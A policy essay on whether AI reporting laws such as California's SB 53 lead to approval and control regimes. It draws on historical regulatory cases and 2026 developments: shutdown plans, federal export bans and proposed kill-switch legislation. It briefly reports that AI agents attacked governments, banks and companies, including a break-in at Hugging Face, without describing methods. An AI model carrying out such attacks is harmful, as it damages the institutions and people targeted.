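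| | Earlier rule | Later rule | What preceded the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medicines | Sale allowed after 60 days' silence (1938) | Positive decision needed (1962) | Thalidomide |
| US chemicals | Production allowed after 90 days' silence (1976) | Agency finding needed (2016) | A lost court case, state laws, stricter European rules |
| US food factories | Registration as a list (2002) | Registration that officials can suspend (2011) | Outbreaks of food poisoning |
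| US encryption source code | Export licence (1990s) | Emailed notice (2000), then mostly nothing (2021) | Lost sales, lawsuits |
| EU data processing | General notice (1995) | No general notice, but consultation on high risks (2018) | Burden with little benefit |

### What a fair sample would look like

These histories are well known because the rules changed, so they are a poor guide to how often reporting duties become approval duties. Suppose legislatures pass 200 reporting laws, 10 of which become approval laws within 30 years, and also pass 5 approval laws with no earlier reporting duty. Only 5% of the reporting laws would have become approval laws, but someone who studied only the 15 approval laws might overestimate that share, because two-thirds of them began as reporting laws.

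Even the 5% means little without a comparison. If 5 out of 100 similar activities with no reporting duty also came to need approval, the reporting duty would have made no difference. Similar activities are hard to find, because legislators tend to require reports about activities that already worry them, and those are the most likely to need approval later anyway.

Many reporting duties have not become approval duties. American factories have reported their toxic emissions since the late 1980s under a law passed after the Bhopal disaster in India. The government roughly doubled the list of chemicals in the 1990s, but factories still only have to report their emissions. Merger notification is 50 years old, and companies may still close a deal if the agencies stay silent. Reporting rules do seem to expand in scope fairly often, which matters to the small companies they reach. In the examples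 that come to mind, they turn into approval rules less often, but nobody seems to have counted properly. A proper study would list every reporting duty adopted in a given period, including the obscure ones, and follow each for decades.

### California's fourteen months

California's SB 53 could be the start of a shift from reporting duties to government control. The state's November 2026 plan for safety standards and emergency shutdowns would also regulate AI research. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, developers would report every quarter what share of their computing power goes to AI that does AI research, and the state could cap that share. This single proposal moves from reporting to control, since the state could not enforce a cap without the reports.

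The reporting law helped with the plan in some ways. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, advised on the plan, according to the Governor of California. A researcher who worked on the Carnegie study of how to implement SB 53 has since joined that office. California is building up the staff an approval system would need.

California's reporting law, SB 53, was a retreat from earlier, stricter proposals that its sponsors never gave up. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours and penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. In January 2026, the month SB 53 took effect, the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* (2026) analysed a ballot initiative for a state commission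 to regulate frontier companies. In February, SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, predicted that third-party audits could return under the next governor (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026)).

After AI agents attacked governments, banks and companies that summer, Newsom convened the experts behind the plan, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. By mid-September, half of American adults wanted to pause AI development, according to a poll cited in Frazier (2026), *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* OpenAI itself disclosed the best-known incident, the break-in at Hugging Face, and the state has yet to publish its first summary of the reports it receives. As in 1962, a frightening event revived earlier proposals, and the information the law was designed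 to produce played little visible part in reviving them.

"Creep" is also an odd word for something supporters announced in advance. They presented SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules, and Ziosi and colleagues write that it should not be the "final chapter". A legislator who voted for it could have known that more might follow, but not whether the evidence would lead to stricter or looser rules. So far the legislature has had hardly any official evidence to consider.

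The legislature may also narrow the plan. Wiblin notes that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, left out the cap on AI research when he welcomed the plan. A law passed next year would normally take effect only in January 2028, unless two-thirds of both houses vote to treat it as urgent or the governor calls a special session. The two audit laws Newsom signed in September were mild. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that neither requires a developer to hire an auditor. A developer that does can cite the audit in its defence if sued.

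Not all other states have moved towards stricter rules. New York's legislature passed a bill that would have barred companies from releasing models with unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to ARI, but the amended law resembles California's. Connecticut adopted a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to *United States*, a survey of the new rules by the lawyer Tam.

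Even the November plan would not require approval for an ordinary release. Suppose it became law with a 5% limit on dangerous answers, and the invented developer finished its tests on 1 March. An evaluator working with the developer would send the state the unredacted results, 3 failures in 100 attempts, and the developer could still launch on 15 March. But the plan would require the developer to prove compliance, and that result cannot prove a rate below 5%. A court could make such proof a condition of developing more models. The developer would in effect need a licence for its next model, though a judge, not an agency, would have imposed the requirement.

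### Washington without a reporting law

If reporting duties were the main cause of these proposals, a government without a reporting law should have moved less toward requiring approval. The federal government is a rough comparison, because President Trump ended its only reporting duty in January 2025, about 15 months after President Biden created it. The duty never became an approval requirement. Trump could end it alone, but a statute like SB 53 is harder to remove.

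Yet by the end of July 2026, federal officials had banned two models and approved OpenAI's first customers for a third, and members of Congress had introduced bills for emergency orders and licensed evaluators. Amuse on X's newsletter *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, which raises concerns about a shortage of evaluators, reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer wants compulsory government review of the most advanced models and considers outside audits insufficient. Washington therefore got tougher without a reporting law at about the same time as California, which had one. The comparison is loose because the same companies, incidents and advocates influenced both governments, but it suggests that the models' abilities and the incidents mattered more than reporting duties.

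Part of the earlier system survived. The Commerce Department announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, just after Biden's order. The Trump administration kept it but renamed it CAISI, and in June 2026 its staff tested the models that the government was holding back. Without those testers, officials would have had less reason to think they could judge a model at all. This is an example of Volokh's cost mechanism, although the testing institute lowered the cost, not the reporting duty, which had already ended.

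### Whether silence leads to cruder tools

Supporters of reporting laws make the opposite argument, that an unprepared government will use whatever power is nearest when it is frightened. Their best example is the June 2026 letter to Anthropic. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" and proposes as a remedy the AI Kill Switch Act, which combines incident reports with graduated orders.

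Officials had improvised in the same way in 1937, when no law required drugs to be safe. The FDA could seize the poisonous medicine only because its maker had called it an elixir, which meant that it should contain alcohol, and it contained none. Congress passed the strict drug law the next year.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare such improvisation to programmers' quick fixes, which make every later change harder. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this approach "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

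The weak point of the argument is that officials did not lack information in June. They had tested Fable before its launch, and Amazon told them about the flaw, so a duty to report would have added little. They lacked a power suited to the problem, with conditions for using and ending it. The June episode therefore supports a narrow law on stop orders better than a reporting duty alone.

Even if Congress passed a suitable law, officials could still use the cruder export rules, and might prefer them because courts have so little power over them. To prevent this, Congress would have to make the new law's procedure the only one, as the FRONTIER Act would for catastrophic risks.

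The export power did not expire with the June ban, though an opponent of regulation might prefer that crude tool because the ban lasted 19 days, while the drug law of 1962 is still in force. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the power a standing tool for this administration and any later one. According to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Emil Michael, the vice chair of the administration's AI task force, has since said that the government will probably use export controls again on a company that does not cooperate. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reports that the research firm Gartner also expects more such interventions. Opponents have a better chance of fighting the gradual expansion of a reporting law, which happens through votes they can see coming, than an export ban imposed by a letter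 on a Friday evening.

### Safeguards

Legislators who want to require reports but not approval can write limits into the law. These limits mainly constrain officials, because a later legislature can repeal them by an ordinary vote.

A sunset clause makes a law expire unless legislators renew it, so supporters of a power have to defend it again. Sunset clauses have a mixed record. Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it kept extending the other two until it let them lapse in 2020. A renewal date can also help people who want to expand a power, since it guarantees them a bill to amend. Sunsets seem more useful for individual orders than for whole laws. Under the FRONTIER Act, each emergency order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to lift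 it once the developer met them, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

A clause that forbids licensing stops officials from reading an approval power into a reporting law, but they can still use a different law, as the June letter to Anthropic showed. A ban works better when it also stops the government from building what it would need to run an approval system. In 1986 Congress forbade the federal government to create a register of gun owners, and the federal centre that traces guns used in crimes still relies on records that its staff cannot search by owner's name. The ban has guarded against Volokh's best-known worry for 40 years, but it has slowed criminal investigations. An AI law could similarly forbid the agency to keep the models it tests. That would make it harder to turn the agency into a licensing authority, but also harder for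 the agency to check whether a safeguard still holds a year later.

Castro, who opposes pre-approval but supports voluntary testing, notes that developers generally don't object to giving the government access. He thinks the important question is what officials do afterwards, since they could, for instance, impose conditions through government contracts. A law could address this by allowing officials to use test results for warnings and research but not for deciding who gets a contract. The US census had a similar rule, which barred officials from using people's answers against them. Congress suspended it during the Second World War, and the Census Bureau helped the army locate Japanese Americans for internment. So a crisis can remove this protection too, though suspending the census rule at least required a vote.

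Narrow grounds keep a power to stop releases from becoming a general veto. They should be easier to defend if lawmakers fix them in the statute and leave the list of covered models flexible, because computing thresholds go out of date. But with a flexible list, the law could expand to cover more models. SB 53 limits this risk by leaving any change to its definitions to the legislature. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a broader Michigan bill, which has no computing threshold and would cover any company that had spent $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

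Court review is the strongest protection against officials stretching a law, the kind of creep the British task force described. The Cato Institute complains that the executive branch can currently restrict a model without published criteria, stated reasons or an appeal. According to UA.News, California's plan would provide an appeal and require the Office of Emergency Services to investigate after every shutdown order and update its guidance.

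Strict court rulings can also prompt new laws. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the EPA's ban on asbestos, largely because the agency had not shown that the ban was the least burdensome way to deal with the risk. The EPA hardly used that power again, and reformers spent the next 25 years citing the case as proof that the chemicals law did not work. Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016, in the same act that stopped treating the agency's silence as consent. California's plan would similarly require a shutdown order to be the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. If a court applied that standard as severely, officials would lose a power they might need, and advocates of licensing would gain a stronger argument.
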